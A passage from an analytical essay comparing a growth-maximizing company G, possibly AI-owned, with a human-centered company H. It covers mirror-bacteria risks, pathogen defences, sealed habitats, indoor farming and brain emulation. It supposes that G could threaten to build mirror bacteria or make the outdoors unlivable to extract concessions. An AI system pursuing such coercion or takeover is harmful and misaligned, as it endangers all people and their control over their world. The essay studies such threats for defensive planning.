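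The defences that work against a pandemic would be much weaker here. Staying away from other people wouldn't help if the pathogen blew in from a tree outside. People would need antibiotics every day for life, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US production, including antibiotics for farm animals, would cover only about 10% of Americans. Respirators with a protection factor of 100 might not be enough for outdoor work. Giving powered respirators to a tenth of the world's people all year would cost $1.5 to 4.4 trillion, up to 7% of H's income in the first year. Protecting crops would cost far more. The greenhouses in the earlier example would cost $800 trillion, and they would also need filtered air.

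Not making mirror bacteria costs almost nothing by comparison. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (ECOticias, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the WHO supported work on mirror molecules and firm limits on mirror organisms that can reproduce.

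Most of the relevant scientists, including many who once hoped to build mirror bacteria, agree that nobody should create mirror life unless future research shows convincingly that it wouldn't pose severe risks. Nearly 100 experts signed a statement to that effect at a 2025 conference, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder has only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and quotes a biosecurity expert disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to binding rules later.

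The remaining disagreement is about how early to stop research toward mirror life. Stopping just short of a living cell would leave much less work for someone reckless to finish, but stopping much earlier would mean giving up more useful research. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life is growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Snyder-Beattie guesses that scientists' near-agreement to stop has already cut the risk by a factor of two to four.

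That agreement depends on everyone involved having a body. Snyder-Beattie doubts that even North Korea would want mirror bacteria as a weapon, since they could kill its own leaders. They couldn't infect an AI that owned G, and a human owner might expect to survive in a sealed shelter. H would then have to use inspections, or threats against something G values, to stop G from building mirror bacteria.

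### What AI does for each side

Greenblatt and Buterin expect very capable AI to make good physical protection available soon, and Greenblatt expects this within a year or two. Snyder-Beattie's argument about walls and filters supports this expectation. He also thinks AI should favour the defender in detection, because recognizing a dangerous organism ought to be easier than designing one. Robots could also make respirators and filters quickly.

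Others expect attackers to keep their lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that better AI may not be enough, because even a very capable system might fail to find a cure for something that a weaker one helped make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. AI models have improved considerably since the report appeared in February. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI started adding stronger biological safeguards to some models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help people with little training cause serious harm. Such safeguards are hard to enforce on models that anyone can download and modify.

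An attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill, which AI advice can't fully replace. G would have both, so its main obstacle would be H's defences and ability to retaliate.

The optimists and pessimists are partly talking about different defences. The pessimists' argument is stronger for cures and vaccines, which H can develop only after it identifies the pathogen, than for barriers, which don't depend on the pathogen's design. But barriers take a year or two to put in place, which is a long time when a disease doubles every three days. H can shorten this dangerous period by buying respirators now, since they require no new technology. The plan in *The Four Pillars* could provide them for critical workers in the United States by the end of 2027, for less than the government spends on its stockpile in a year.

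## Sealed habitats: the price of living without a habitable planet

Respirators and filters could protect people from a plague until it was safe to go outside again. If G, the growth maximizer, made the outdoors permanently unlivable, H, the human-centered company, would have to house everyone and grow their food indoors for good. The cost of doing that is the most H would ever have to pay for clean air or a cool planet just to keep people alive, so it also limits what G can demand for sparing the outdoors. For eight billion people, the main expense would be 40 to 80 terawatts of electricity for growing crops under lamps. H couldn't supply that much today, but it probably could after ten or fifteen years of very fast growth.

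### What one person needs each day

Space agencies know in detail what a person uses because they have to launch it. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) requires at least 2.5 litres of drinking water and an average of 3,035 kilocalories a day for each astronaut, well above the 2,100 or so kilocalories that people of all ages need on average. The water figure in the table comes from the National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* and includes washing and laundry, while the figures for oxygen and body heat come from Lunarpedia's *Needs and Effluents*. The last column is a rough estimate of the electricity H would need to supply each item itself.

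| Need | Amount per person per day | Average electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.84 kilograms | 220 watts, by splitting water |
| Water for all uses | 30 litres | 4 watts, by desalination |
| Removal of body heat | 3.3 kilowatt-hours (137 watts) | 50 watts, by air conditioning |
| Food | 2,100 kilocalories | 5,000 to 10,000 watts, by growing crops under lamps |

Producing food takes far more electricity than everything else in a sealed habitat combined. H might not have to make oxygen, because it could filter and cool outside air, which can contain plenty of oxygen even when it is hot or poisonous. Crops grown indoors would also release about as much oxygen as people use to metabolize the food.

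### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a glass structure in the Arizona desert, was the largest attempt to keep people alive in a sealed building. Eight people moved in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years. The building covered 1.28 hectares, or 1,600 square metres per person, and contained a small rainforest, savannah, desert, marsh and ocean as well as a farm. Plants grew in sunlight, while a power plant outside supplied electricity, heating and cooling.

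Biosphere 2's farm had about 250 square metres per person, an eighth of the world's average cropland per person. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994), co-written by two of the crew, describes the first year. The crew ate an average of 2,125 kilocalories a day and spent about a third of their time growing and processing food. The glass and its frame blocked about half of the sunlight, and the crew could not use pesticides because they would have poisoned such a small volume of air. The crew were often hungry and lost about 16% of their weight. Disease ruined several crops, and the crew ate so many sweet potatoes that their skin turned orange, according to Macmillan's *A desert experiment gone awry*. Over the two years, they grew about 80% of their food (Discover's *Life Under the Bubble*).

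The loss of oxygen was a more serious problem. Oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to 16% in the first year and to about 14.5% by January 1993, equivalent to living at 4,000 metres. Some of the crew were exhausted and had trouble breathing in their sleep, so the managers pumped in more oxygen.

Eight people would have taken about six years to breathe the missing oxygen. Soil microbes had consumed most of it. The designers had put about 540 tonnes of organic carbon in the soil to feed the young ecosystems, and breaking down about 1% of that carbon would have used up all the missing oxygen. Plants could have turned the resulting carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of it first. Without this absorption, carbon dioxide would have made the air unbreathable much sooner, according to a McGraw Hill case study.

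A small sealed habitat also changes faster than a planet. Nelson and colleagues calculated that carbon dioxide stayed in the building's air for four days on average, compared with about three years outdoors. They could tell from the daily readings when a cloud had passed over.

Of the 25 vertebrate species brought in, 18 died out, according to McGraw Hill, along with all the pollinating insects. Cockroaches and ants thrived.

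Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote about the project early on, gave its budget as $30 million. It eventually cost $150 million, according to the US Department of Energy's *Biosphere 2*, or nearly $200 million, according to McGraw Hill, plus about $1 million a year for energy. Even at $150 million, housing everyone on Earth this way would cost 750 times the $200 trillion that H has in the earlier examples. However, most of the building was for ecosystems, and some of the problems were fixable. A second crew in 1994 grew all its food and needed no extra oxygen, though it stayed only about six months.

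### The space station and Lunar Palace

The International Space Station uses machines where Biosphere 2 used plants and soil. In 2023, NASA announced that the station had reached the goal of recovering 98% of its water. A new device that extracts water from the brine left over from urine had raised the figure from 94%, according to Republic World's *NASA astronauts achieve new milestone by recovering water from urine in Space*.

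Oxygen is harder to recycle. The station's equipment can recover only about half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide the crew exhales. A reactor combines this gas with hydrogen to make water, which other equipment can split to get oxygen. But the reaction also makes methane, and venting it wastes hydrogen. Cargo ships bring more water and oxygen every few months, according to Freethink's *NASA now recycles 98% of astronauts’ urine and sweat*. They also bring nearly all the food. NASA spends roughly $3 billion a year on the station, which is more than $400 million for each of the seven people usually on board. Most of this pays for rockets, research and ground staff, so it is a poor guide to what a habitat on Earth would cost.

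Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, has come closer to supporting itself. Two groups of four volunteers took turns living there during a 370-day test that ended in 2018. Beihang University, which runs the laboratory, reports a closure of 98.2%, meaning that the system recycled that share of the materials its crew needed. The volunteers recycled all their oxygen and water and produced 73% of their food by dry weight, including some protein from mealworms. They grew their crops on stacked shelves that provided 30 square metres per person, about an eighth of the area per person on the Biosphere 2 farm. They saved this space by using lamps, some of which were on 24 hours a day.

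H wouldn't need to match that level of recycling. A habitat on Earth could take in outside air and dirty water, clean them, and dump its waste outdoors.

### Growing food under lamps

Most of the electricity in an indoor farm never becomes food. Lamps lose about half of it as heat, and plants store only a small part of the light they receive. Lovat, Noor and Milo (2025) compared 19 studies in *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations*. They concluded that good indoor farms now turn 1 to 2% of their electricity into food energy. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, so the power needed per person is between

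100 W ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 W and 100 W ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 W.

For eight billion people, this comes to 40 to 80 terawatts, two to four times the world's present energy use and at least eleven times its electricity use. But it is only 0.4 to 0.8% of the 10,000 terawatts (10¹⁶ watts) that 100 trillion robots would use in the earlier example.

Lunar Palace probably needed a similar amount of power. At the light levels its crew used, efficient lamps would draw roughly 3 to 5 kilowatts per person to grow about three quarters of the food. Wheat might need more than this, because people can eat only about half of the plant but nearly all of a lettuce. But Lovat and colleagues put the biological limit on efficiency at roughly 10%. A farm that reached it would need only 1 kilowatt per person, or 8 terawatts for everyone.

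At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 40 to 80 terawatts would cost $14 to 28 trillion a year, or 12 to 23% of world output. H would also have to build the farms. *The Impact of a Six-Hour Light–Dark Cycle on Wheat Ear Emergence* cites a calculation that a ten-layer indoor farm could grow 700 tonnes of wheat per hectare a year, 220 times the yield of an average field. At that yield, about 26,000 square kilometres of farms, roughly the area of Sicily, could feed everyone. If each square metre of shelf cost $1,000, including its lamps and its share of the building, the farms would cost $260 trillion. The $1,000 figure is a guess, and robots might build the farms for much less.

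Powering the lamps with solar panels would take far more land than the farms. At 10 watts per square metre, 40 to 80 terawatts would require 4 to 8 million square kilometres of panels, up to half the area of today's cropland. Sealed greenhouses that used sunlight directly would need only about 2 million square kilometres at Biosphere 2's 250 square metres per person. They would cost $100 trillion at $50 per square metre, the price of a cheap ordinary greenhouse, but Biosphere 2 cost about $12,000 per square metre. Lamps have the advantage of working under any sky, provided they have a source of power.

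Nearly all this electricity would turn into heat, which H would have to pump outside. Even if the outdoor air were 100 °C, an ideal heat pump keeping a farm at 25 °C would need only a quarter of a watt for each watt of heat it removed. A real one might need half a watt, which would raise the total to between 60 and 120 terawatts. So H could, in principle, keep people alive on a planet far too hot for them, though the habitats would depend completely on their cooling systems.

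### Food from microbes

Microbes can make food with much less electricity than plants under lamps. Some bacteria get their energy from hydrogen, which a factory can make by splitting water, and build their cells from carbon dioxide and ammonia. Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*, estimated that a large factory in 2030 would use about 46 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of dried cells, compared with Lovat and colleagues' figure of about 250 for crops, even at 2% efficiency. If the cells contain as much energy as other dry food, the process is about 10% efficient, which matches the theoretical limit for plants under lamps. Some of the data came from Solar Foods, a company that makes this kind of protein and employs some of the researchers.

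People couldn't live on these cells alone. The cells are about 65% protein, and *Turning Waste into Taste* warns that their high RNA content can cause gout and kidney stones. If H used them only to provide 60 grams of protein per person per day, that would take about 180 watts per person and supply about a sixth of each person's calories. If the rest still came from crops under lamps, the total for eight billion people would fall only from 40–80 terawatts to about 34–67.

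A bigger saving would require other ways to make fats and carbohydrates. Germany made edible fat from coal during the Second World War, and chemists have proposed making sugar from wood, which would work only while there are still forests. If all food could be made as efficiently as the microbes, people would need 8 terawatts in total, less than half of what the world uses now.

Researchers have estimated how quickly such production could grow as part of their work on "resilient foods", which people could still produce in large amounts if a nuclear war, huge volcanic eruption or similar disaster darkened the sky for years. García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Potential of Microbial Protein from Hydrogen for Preventing Mass Starvation* that hydrogen-fed microbes could meet the world's protein needs within six years. They advised building only enough factories to meet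 those needs, because most other emergency foods would be cheaper. Microbes fed on natural gas could meet them within five years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per dry kilogram, according to García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022) in *Methane Single Cell Protein*.

These are estimates of what an emergency programme could achieve. Under Fasihi and colleagues' commercial plan, the industry would make 30 million tonnes of protein a year by 2050, about a sixth of what eight billion people would need at 60 grams a day.

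### When H could afford it

Sealed farms would be a fixed cost for H. The next table therefore adds the $260 trillion cost of building them to an endowment of $47 to 93 trillion, which would pay for their electricity if it earned a 30% return. The table assumes that H's wealth also grows at 30% until people move indoors.

| When people move indoors | H's wealth by then | Cost as a share of H's wealth |
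|---|---|---|
| Now | $200 trillion | more than 150% |
| In 5 years | $900 trillion | 34 to 39% |
| In 10 years | $4,000 trillion | 8 to 9% |
| In 15 years | $18,000 trillion | about 2% |

At this growth rate, waste heat would take about 15 years to warm the planet as much as doubling carbon dioxide would. If heat were the only thing that forced people indoors, H could probably afford to protect them, although the farms would then take 4 to 9% of all the energy it used. A plague that killed crops, or the loss of farmland to solar panels, could come much sooner. If H began one ninth as large as G, the cost after 15 years would be 15 to 18% of its wealth.

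H would also have to start building the farms years before it needed them. García Martínez and colleagues allow six years for protein alone. Stored food could hardly fill such a gap, because six years of grain for eight billion people would weigh about 11 billion tonnes, more than three times the world's annual harvest. *Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) stresses fast expansion and international trade, which would be difficult if H were already under attack.

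### Breakdowns and attacks

No sealed habitat that recycles its air and grows its food has run for a decade with people inside. The space station has been occupied since 2000, but only with regular deliveries of spare parts. *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* reports that the station's brine processor, planned as a one-year demonstration, had been running for three years. This is encouraging, but H would need equipment that lasts for generations or robots that can always replace it.

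Suppose that H housed eight billion people in separate habitats of 10,000, and that each habitat had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of failing and killing everyone inside. About 800 habitats would fail every year, killing eight million people, more than a tenth of the number who now die each year from all causes. H could reduce the toll by connecting the habitats so that people could escape to the next one, but fires and infections could then spread between them.

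People in a sealed habitat could survive a short power cut. When the Lunar Palace researchers switched off the power for up to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. At that rate, the air would take five or six days to become immediately dangerous, though on a very hot planet the heat would probably kill people first.

An attacker would therefore aim for the power supply. G wouldn't need to break into any habitats if it could destroy the solar farms or cables that powered them. H could put reactors and several months of food inside each habitat, which would make a single strike less deadly but cost more. The habitats would at least protect against pathogens, since they would already filter their air, and their crops would be safer from mirror bacteria than crops in open fields.

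### What people would lose

The estimate covers human survival but leaves out almost all other life on Earth. Many species died in Biosphere 2, so H couldn't expect to save much of that life in sealed habitats. At Biosphere 2's cost per square metre, enclosing 1% of the world's forests would cost about $4,800 trillion, 24 times H's starting wealth. Freezing seeds and animal cells would be far cheaper, but they would be useful only if somebody made the planet habitable again.

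Many people might refuse to move. The Biosphere 2 crew split into two factions that barely spoke to each other, though they kept working together. Liu Guanghui, a Lunar Palace volunteer, wasn't mentally prepared at first but gradually got used to life inside, according to CGTN's *China's 'Lunar Palace' breaks record after 365+5 days*. Both crews had chosen to go in and knew roughly when they would come out. Children born in H's habitats would not have chosen to live there or know when they could leave. Since H's goal is for people to live well, it should be willing to spend much more on saving the outdoors than the habitats would cost.

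## Brain emulation and enhancement: making people less fragile

H, the human-centered company, could try to change what people need instead of protecting their surroundings. Medicine can only slightly widen the range of conditions a body tolerates. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as that brain would. It could in principle free people from needing air, food and mild weather, but nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain. On today's chips, an emulated person might use over a thousand times as much electricity as a living person fed from indoor farms.

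### What medicine can change

Vaccines are the cheapest enhancement, and some people have inherited similar protection against a single germ. People with two copies of a mutation in the CCR5 gene are almost immune to the most common strains of HIV. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited this gene in the embryos of twin girls, and he later went to prison for it. Researchers at Harvard have given bacteria much broader protection by changing their genetic code so that viruses can't reproduce in them. Doing the same for people would take many thousands of edits per cell and wouldn't protect them from bacteria.

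People can also adapt to thin air. Many Tibetans carry a variant of the gene EPAS1 that keeps their blood from thickening too much at high altitude. The highest permanent town, La Rinconada in Peru, is at 5,100 metres, where a breath contains about half as much oxygen as at sea level, equivalent to breathing sea-level air with 11% oxygen. Unadapted people faint at levels only slightly lower than this, and many residents have chronic mountain sickness.

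Heat tolerance has less room to improve. The wet-bulb limit is 35 °C because skin has to stay cooler than the rest of the body, which is at about 37 °C. Many birds have a body temperature of about 41 °C. If gene editing could raise people's to the same level, the limit might rise to 39 °C. Suppose H would otherwise stop expanding industry once waste heat had warmed the world by 3 °C. Tolerating another 4 °C would let industry grow by a further factor of about 2.3, which would take less than three years if industry doubled every 2.3 years.

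Smaller people would need less food. Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) suggested in *Human Engineering and Climate Change* that parents might choose to have shorter children to reduce emissions. Making Americans 15 centimetres shorter would cut the energy they use at rest by 15 to 18%. If everyone's food needs fell by the same percentage, indoor farms would still use 33 to 68 terawatts, more than the world uses now.

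All of this would be slow or expensive. Editing embryos helps only the next generation, and G, the growth maximizer, could grow nearly 2,000-fold in 25 years. Adults can have some of their cells edited, but the first approved treatment of this kind, for sickle cell disease, has a US list price of $2.2 million. Treating everyone at that price would cost 88 times the $200 trillion that H owns in the earlier examples. The price would surely fall, but no known edit would let people live without oxygen or food.

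### How to emulate a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate their style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

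1. Researchers record the activity of neurons, or nerve cells, in a living brain. They use implanted electrodes or add proteins that glow when a neuron is active.
2. They preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its cells in place. They then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick for an electron microscope, or swell the tissue with a gel until a light microscope can show the connections.
3. Software traces each neuron through the images and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. People correct places where the software has split one neuron or merged two. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.
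4. Modellers give each neuron equations that describe how it responds to its inputs, and give each synapse a strength. They also need rules for how synapses change with experience, since brains learn this way.
5. A computer runs the whole model, connected to a virtual body or a robot. Researchers compare its behaviour with the original recordings and correct the model.

The second step destroys the brain, so emulating a person this way would kill the original.

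### Flies, mice and the first human-sized model

The largest complete connectome is that of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026, presents a map of the fly's entire brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. Researchers had already mapped the 139,255 neurons of a female's brain, which took 33 person-years of manual checking, as Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

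In 2024, Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a simple model. They gave every neuron the same settings and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to those that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that most of the virtual brain was silenced during this test, and that the model didn't fly, socialize or learn.

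In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of the same brain to a virtual body that walks and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) calls the fly the first animal with a working digital brain, but adds that it can't form memories. Mineault disagrees and writes, "we have not uploaded flies". Hobbyists have since made the male fly's connectome run the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. But in most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find, the wiring doesn't connect the fly's senses to its movements. One virtual fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, but it has learned only one track and makes little use of what it sees.

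The biggest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS project published it in 2025. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had checked the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 neurons. Also in 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex at rest on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation didn't copy any particular mouse's cortex, because nobody has a complete mouse connectome.

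In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to Schons, they used 14,000 graphics chips, and the model ran at 1/120th of normal speed. They had to guess most of the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer synapses than a real one has.

### Costs and dates

Mapping the first worm in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Mapping small animals now costs around $100 per neuron, and at that rate a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading toward $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total for a human brain down to $86 billion.

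| Project | Estimated cost | When or how long |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome, a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust | $7 to 21 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Mouse connectome with newer methods | $100 million to a few hundred million | About five years |
| First human connectome | About $100 billion | No date given |
| First convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| First human emulation | Tens of billions | Late 2040s |

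All but the first row are Schons's estimates. The newer methods are cheaper mainly because software can do nearly all the checking. Schons adds that an emulation could easily cost ten times as much, and a human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away.

These dates may be too late for a world with very capable AI. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, since tissue takes time to prepare and study. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* accepts this limit but still suggests that superintelligent AI could produce a human emulation in about six months if everything went right the first time, and more realistically in over a year. These rough estimates come partly from Anthropic's AI model Claude. Even this timeline would leave H exposed,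 because a pathogen attack could take much less than a year.

### What scientists still can't do

Scientists mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm, even though it has only about 300 neurons. One reason is a lack of recordings of neural activity. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes. Whole-brain recordings of mammals may remain impossible for a long time because light scatters in deep tissue.

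As Mineault explains, a connectome also leaves out the exact strength and delay of synapses and the electrical properties of each cell, though it gives the number of synapses between two neurons. Different combinations of values for these properties can produce similar activity, so a model can match the recordings with the wrong values. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to use small animals to learn rules for working out a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then apply those rules to larger brains.

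Learning is probably the hardest part. To find out how synapses change over days, researchers would have to watch the same ones repeatedly in a living brain, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. Small chemical changes can also have large effects on a mind, as when antidepressants alter emotions or some sedatives impair memory. The forum post warns that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane".

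The first successful brain emulation probably wouldn't preserve any individual person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, producing a generic human mind without any particular person's memories. A human-centered economy needs emulations of particular people, which are harder to make.

### What an emulated person would need

An emulated person couldn't catch a disease, and could live in a server hall cooled by 45 °C water. H's people would then need roughly the same surroundings as G's machines, which would restore much of the symmetry that the strategy-stealing assumption depends on. H could also keep backups in distant places, so destroying one data centre would kill nobody.

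The hardware would be very expensive at first. According to the forum post, one emulated person would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because the synapse data would take up 3 to 5 petabytes of fast memory. Renting 20,000 chips costs about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. After 15 years of 30% growth, H's entire income would be about $675,000 per person, so the price would have to fall more than 500-fold before H could emulate everyone.

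An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would use

20,000 × 700 W = 14 megawatts,

compared with the 5 to 10 kilowatts needed to grow one person's food under lamps. For eight billion people, this would be 112,000 terawatts, nearly as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The chips would probably draw less than their maximum, because most of them would be there for their memory. But even at a tenth of the power, emulating everyone would heat the planet far beyond any safe limit.

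A simpler model might need much less computing. Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's abilities takes around 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what one H100 can do. On that basis, everyone could run on 5.6 terawatts, a small fraction of what indoor farms would use. But matching a brain's abilities is easier than reproducing a particular person. The forum post expresses doubt that a compressed model could stay true to someone's thoughts and beliefs over months or years.

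Scanning people would also have to become more than 100,000 times cheaper to compete with the indoor farms in the earlier example. Those farms would cost about $32,500 per person to build. The forum post puts the cost of equipment and imaging for one human brain at roughly $4 billion, with 16,000 microscopes working for a year.

### Storing people until later

H might preserve people now and scan or revive them once it could afford to. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists $45,000 for chemically preserving a brain and $100,000 for a whole body. At the lower price, preserving everyone would cost $360 trillion, slightly more than building and powering indoor farms for them. Most of the fee pays for getting technicians quickly to someone who has just died, so preserving people on a schedule should be much cheaper. The preserved brains would also be far easier to guard than a planet, since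 eight billion of them in two-litre jars would fit into a cube about 250 metres on each side.

Nobody knows whether preserved brains keep what makes a person. McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 US doctors. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough information for revival. Most doctors have no special expertise in how brains store memories, so this is better evidence of medical opinion than of the real odds. About 44% supported starting preservation before the heart stops when a patient has chosen assisted dying, while 29% opposed it.

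No known method can reverse chemical preservation, so revival would probably mean emulation. Freezing might one day allow a biological revival. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys they had kept deeply frozen for up to 100 days, and the rats lived. Nobody has revived a whole mammal after deep freezing.

Storage would make little sense for H while the outdoors was still livable. In the earlier example of a fixed bill, supporting everyone left H only 13% smaller than G. Storing people could save H at most that much, and it would carry a serious risk that none of them ever woke up. Storage would become more attractive if G were about to make the planet unlivable and H had no time to build shelters.

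Stored people would also lose any remaining power. They couldn't work, vote or threaten to withhold anything, so they would depend on H's machines to revive them, perhaps centuries later. If H lost the competition in the meantime, G would have no reason to wake them.

### Whether the copy would be the same person

Philosophers disagree about whether you would survive if a scan destroyed your brain and a computer then ran a perfect model of it. In a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 54% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that uploading is death, while 27% favoured survival. One argument for death is that a scanner could in principle leave the original alive. You would then see the copy as somebody else, and killing you afterwards wouldn't turn the copy into you.

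The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's memories, character and intentions, even if the one who continues isn't strictly the same person. On this view, an upload could be about as good as ordinary survival. This won't reassure someone who cares about keeping their particular body or an unbroken stream of experience.

The copy might also have no experiences at all. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, think an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it ran a perfect emulation. Chalmers has argued against such views by imagining a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would go on describing vivid colours. If their experience had been fading, they would be badly wrong about their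 own mind while still reasoning normally, which Chalmers finds implausible. His argument is a good reason to take the possibility of conscious emulations seriously, but it doesn't prove that they would be conscious.

Experiments may never settle whether an emulation is conscious or is the same person as the original. A faithful emulation would say it was both, because the original would have said so. If H uploaded everyone and was wrong on either point, it would have killed the people it existed to serve, and its economic accounts would not show the loss.

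### Refusal, copying and deletion

Many people would refuse uploading for religious or other reasons. Carboncopies, a brain emulation research group, includes informed consent and fair access in its ethical framework, but consent would mean less if people had to upload to avoid suffocating.

Even a small number of refusals would limit H's savings. If 10% of people kept their bodies, H could feed them from indoor farms for a tenth of what it would cost to feed everyone. But keeping the outdoor air clean costs about as much for 800 million people spread around the world as for eight billion. Emulation would therefore spare H the cost of a habitable planet only if everyone who refused agreed to live in a sealed habitat.

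Emulated people would also face new dangers. Whoever controlled the hardware could copy them, edit their memories, delete them or torture them without leaving a mark. Encryption, backups and laws could reduce these risks, and people with bodies aren't safe from murder or torture either. But someone who stole a person's file could hold thousands of copies of them, far from any court that might protect them.

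*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded person could become extremely powerful by thinking faster and modifying their own mind, and could lose touch with humanity. Speed may be less of a concern at first, since the forum post estimates that early emulations could run at most about five times as fast as a living brain, but an emulation could change its own values at any speed.

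### Competition among digital minds

Uploading wouldn't end the competition with G, and emulated people might start competing with one another. The economist Robin Hanson describes how this could look in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. In his scenario, an employer who needs more workers can copy a good one, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running the hardware. Most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and they work most of the time. The economy doubles about every month. Ordinary humans can no longer compete for jobs, but those who own shares or land can retire comfortably.

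Hanson thinks most ems would still find their lives worth living. He expects them to keep human friendships and feelings, because early emulations would be too complicated to redesign. Bostrom was less optimistic in the 2004 paper that proposed taxing minds devoted only to growth. He imagined uploads replacing parts of their own minds with standard modules that did the same work more efficiently. After enough replacements, the economy might keep growing with nobody conscious left in it. In a second scenario, the minds stay conscious but drop humour, love, art and play, because time spent on them no longer gives them an economic advantage.

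Bostrom acknowledged that some of these habits might last because they are useful. People show off their abilities through art and humour, for example, partly because these are hard to fake. But digital minds could prove their abilities in other ways, such as by letting an inspector examine their code.

Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations arrive before AI that can do most jobs more cheaply, which now looks unlikely. At $40,000 an hour, an early emulation would cost at least 40 times as much as a $200-an-hour expert, and AI systems already do many tasks for a tiny fraction of either cost. Emulated people in H would probably live on its investments, as retired people do. They would have less reason to cut away parts of their minds to become better workers, as long as H limited the number of copies and could afford to support them.

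H's leaders might still be tempted to change them. If a simplified version of a person used half the power, H could put the savings into growth and keep up with G a little more easily. Each simplification might look harmless, and nobody would have a clear test for when too much of the person was gone.

### Whether pressure to upload is itself a loss

Greenblatt expected people's willingness to upload to make protecting them cheaper. It also affects what G can demand. If people thought an emulated life was as good as their current one, and it was cheap to provide, G could gain little by threatening to poison the air. But the threat would be as strong as ever if they thought uploading was death, however good the technology was.

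The option of emulation could also make it easier for H to give up the planet. H's leaders might be enthusiastic about uploading and decide that clean air was no longer worth paying for, even though most people disagreed. Those people could then accept emulation and still be much worse off, as people can be after a peaceful deal in Mohseni's bargaining model.

A company that aims for people to live well should count this as a loss, even if everyone signs a consent form. It could estimate the loss by asking how many people would still choose to upload if they could stay in a healthy body on a habitable planet. Because of G's growth, those who would refuse are giving up something they value, and H could ask how much compensation they would want.
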